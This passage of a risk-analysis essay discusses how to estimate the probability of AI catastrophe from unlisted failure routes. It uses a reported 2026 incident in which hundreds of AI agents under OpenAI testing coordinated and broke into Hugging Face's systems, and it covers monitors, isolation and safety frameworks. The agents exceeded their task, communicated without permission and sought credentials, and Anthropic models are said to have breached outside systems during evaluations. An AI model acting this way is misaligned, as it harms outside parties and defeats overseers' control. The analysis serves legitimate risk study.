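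Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a catch-all is well defined. To know what "everything else" covers, a person would seem to need a complete set of possibilities to subtract her list from, and she can't describe that set. This problem is serious for a catch-all over scientific theories but less serious in a risk estimate, because people could recognize "a catastrophe by 2070 that didn't come from any listed route" afterwards. The analyst still faces the problem when she estimates how likely some piece of evidence would be if an unlisted route existed. Her figures of 20% and 60% for the search were guesses of this kind.

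### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Analysts can use an incident like this to check whether lists of failure routes written before it were complete.

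OpenAI had identified the general danger. In May 2026, its *Frontier Governance Framework* listed four categories of severe risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which included a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user". A year earlier, the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that the company's main safety policy prominently covered the risk of using misaligned models internally, although the reviewer found the planned safeguards inadequate.

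URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's pilot study of four AI companies, reports that METR concluded agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. METR thought the agents couldn't yet make such deployments robust against serious efforts to shut them down.

The particular route seems to have been a surprise. OpenAI's category descriptions mention a model escaping control and malicious people using a model for attacks, but not hundreds of agents with separate tasks joining forces during a test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI described "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which agents had impossible tasks, kept trying for a long time and influenced one another.

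Whether the list was incomplete therefore depends on how finely it divides the routes, just as a Good–Turing estimate depends on how finely incidents are divided into types. An analyst who had estimated the risk of loss of control as a whole had already covered this route, so she shouldn't move any probability out of her catch-all for unlisted routes. An analyst who had added up detailed scenarios had probably missed it.

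Much of what went wrong involved obstacles. OpenAI had tested the agents' isolated environment, and wrote that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already using monitors that read the models' reasoning on many of its training runs, but not on these tests. An analyst who had counted isolation and monitoring as obstacles would have to trust them less. If the analyst lowered the obstacle's chance of working in the worked example from 20% to 10%, the probability of the listed route would rise from 4.1% to 4.6%. A catch-all for unlisted routes could not have covered that increase.

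Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company didn't connect. An internal team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. An assessment can omit a route even when someone in the same organization has already seen part of it happen.

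A policy can also name a danger without settling when the precautions against it apply. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute in February over whether OpenAI's policy required safeguards against misalignment for an earlier model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the model hadn't shown this ability. The agents in July reportedly worked on their own for days.

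### What OpenAI changed, and a second case

OpenAI revised several assumptions after the incident. It now advises organizations not to assume that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction, or that the limits of human attention and coordination will hold attackers back. It also built a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning when they use tools in training or evaluation.

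In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its main safety policy. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* ties the decision to both the breach and a separate finding that the company's upcoming Astra model might have reached the policy's critical level for cyber capabilities.

Outsiders can learn from these changes what OpenAI now worries about, but not how its estimate of the total risk moved. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company estimates the probability of harm from loss of control, but it describes capability levels and gives no probabilities. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI considered the attack already covered by its existing estimate, took the attack's probability out of a reserve, or added that probability to the total.

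The second case came to light because of the first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations. This makes it harder to dismiss the July attack as a peculiarity of one company's setup.

But an analyst should count the two disclosures as one new route, because in both, models under evaluation got into systems outside the test. The second case is therefore better evidence about how common that route is than about how many others are missing. It also shows how much a record of incidents depends on people looking for them. A company that hadn't searched its old evaluations could have sincerely reported no such incidents.

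### How developers treat routes they haven't listed

OpenAI's framework covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", and none of its four categories is for other risks. The company admits that the list is unsettled. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and says its risk levels for loss of control, except those for AI self-improvement, "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially".

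The framework also includes safety margins. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a danger threshold when the company can't rule that out, and it treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do. These are sensible precautions against uncertain numbers, but they apply only to dangers already on the list. A model could be well below every threshold and still cause harm by a route for which no threshold has been set.

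One requirement comes closer to allowing for a failed argument. When OpenAI judges a model's risks acceptable, it records its reasons, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which those reasons might no longer hold. This record is useful for reviewing the decision later, but it can't include conditions that nobody foresaw.

An earlier version of OpenAI's safety policy (OpenAI, 2023) included a process for identifying unknown risks. Such a process can find some of these risks, but it doesn't determine how much probability to reserve for the ones it misses.

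Safety cases have a narrower purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument only that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". A safety case for releasing a model to customers could be sound and still not cover the July attack, which happened during internal testing and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Touzet and colleagues recommend building safety cases on broader risk models, which developers would update after every incident.

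Independent reports are also limited in scope. According to the URIBurner summary, METR's pilot study excluded what it called "indirect undermining of human control", meaning behavior that could make a later takeover easier without seizing power directly. METR's investigation of the July attack did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies, and METR warns that it had to rely heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" for the analysis because there was so much data.

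Stating what an estimate excludes is better than leaving readers to guess, because an analyst can then estimate the missing part herself. Developers could also publish a dated list of failure routes and record, after each incident, whether the list had included the route involved and in how much detail. After a few years, outsiders could see how often the list had omitted a route or described it too vaguely.

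### From a break-in to an extinction

An incident can show that one step of a route to catastrophe is possible. After July 2026, nobody can reasonably give a low probability to AI agents attacking an outside company without a human telling them to. The later steps are much less certain.

Suppose that before the incident an analyst gave a 10% chance to agents breaking out of a test and into outside systems, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that such break-ins would lead to a global catastrophe. Now that the first step has happened, the probability of the route rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, but the total in the worked example would rise only from 7.0% to about 7.1%. If she had put the second step at 1 in 20, the same incident would have raised the route from 0.5% to 5%. The size of the revision depends mostly on the probability of the second step, and the incident provides little evidence about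 that.

More cases wouldn't help much unless there were a great many. If the analyst counts the two disclosures as two break-ins without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 25% chance that the next one leads to a catastrophe. That figure reflects the shortage of cases and shouldn't alarm anyone. The absence of a catastrophe shouldn't be very reassuring either, because later systems will be more capable. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether agents would have behaved even worse in other circumstances, which is more relevant to estimating extinction risk.

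The incident bears on the dispute over whether advanced AI is a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Some evidence favors the second view. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and many continued anyway. OpenAI also didn't connect them to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. But people then shut the models down, and some agents had refused to take part. The agents were also trying to pass a test, not to rule the world, although some began seeking access and credentials for the benefit of the group.

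OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests, and that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the attack. If so, the obstacles are stronger in its products than they were in July. But OpenAI had improved the monitors in its investigation using what it knew about this incident, so their success in replaying it is a poor guide to how they would handle a different one. The company warns that "future incidents may not resemble this one".

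An incident can even lower the risk estimate if it prompts a stronger response than the analyst expected. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, and other developers or governments may also respond. The analyst could then give more weight to such responses as an obstacle to failure.
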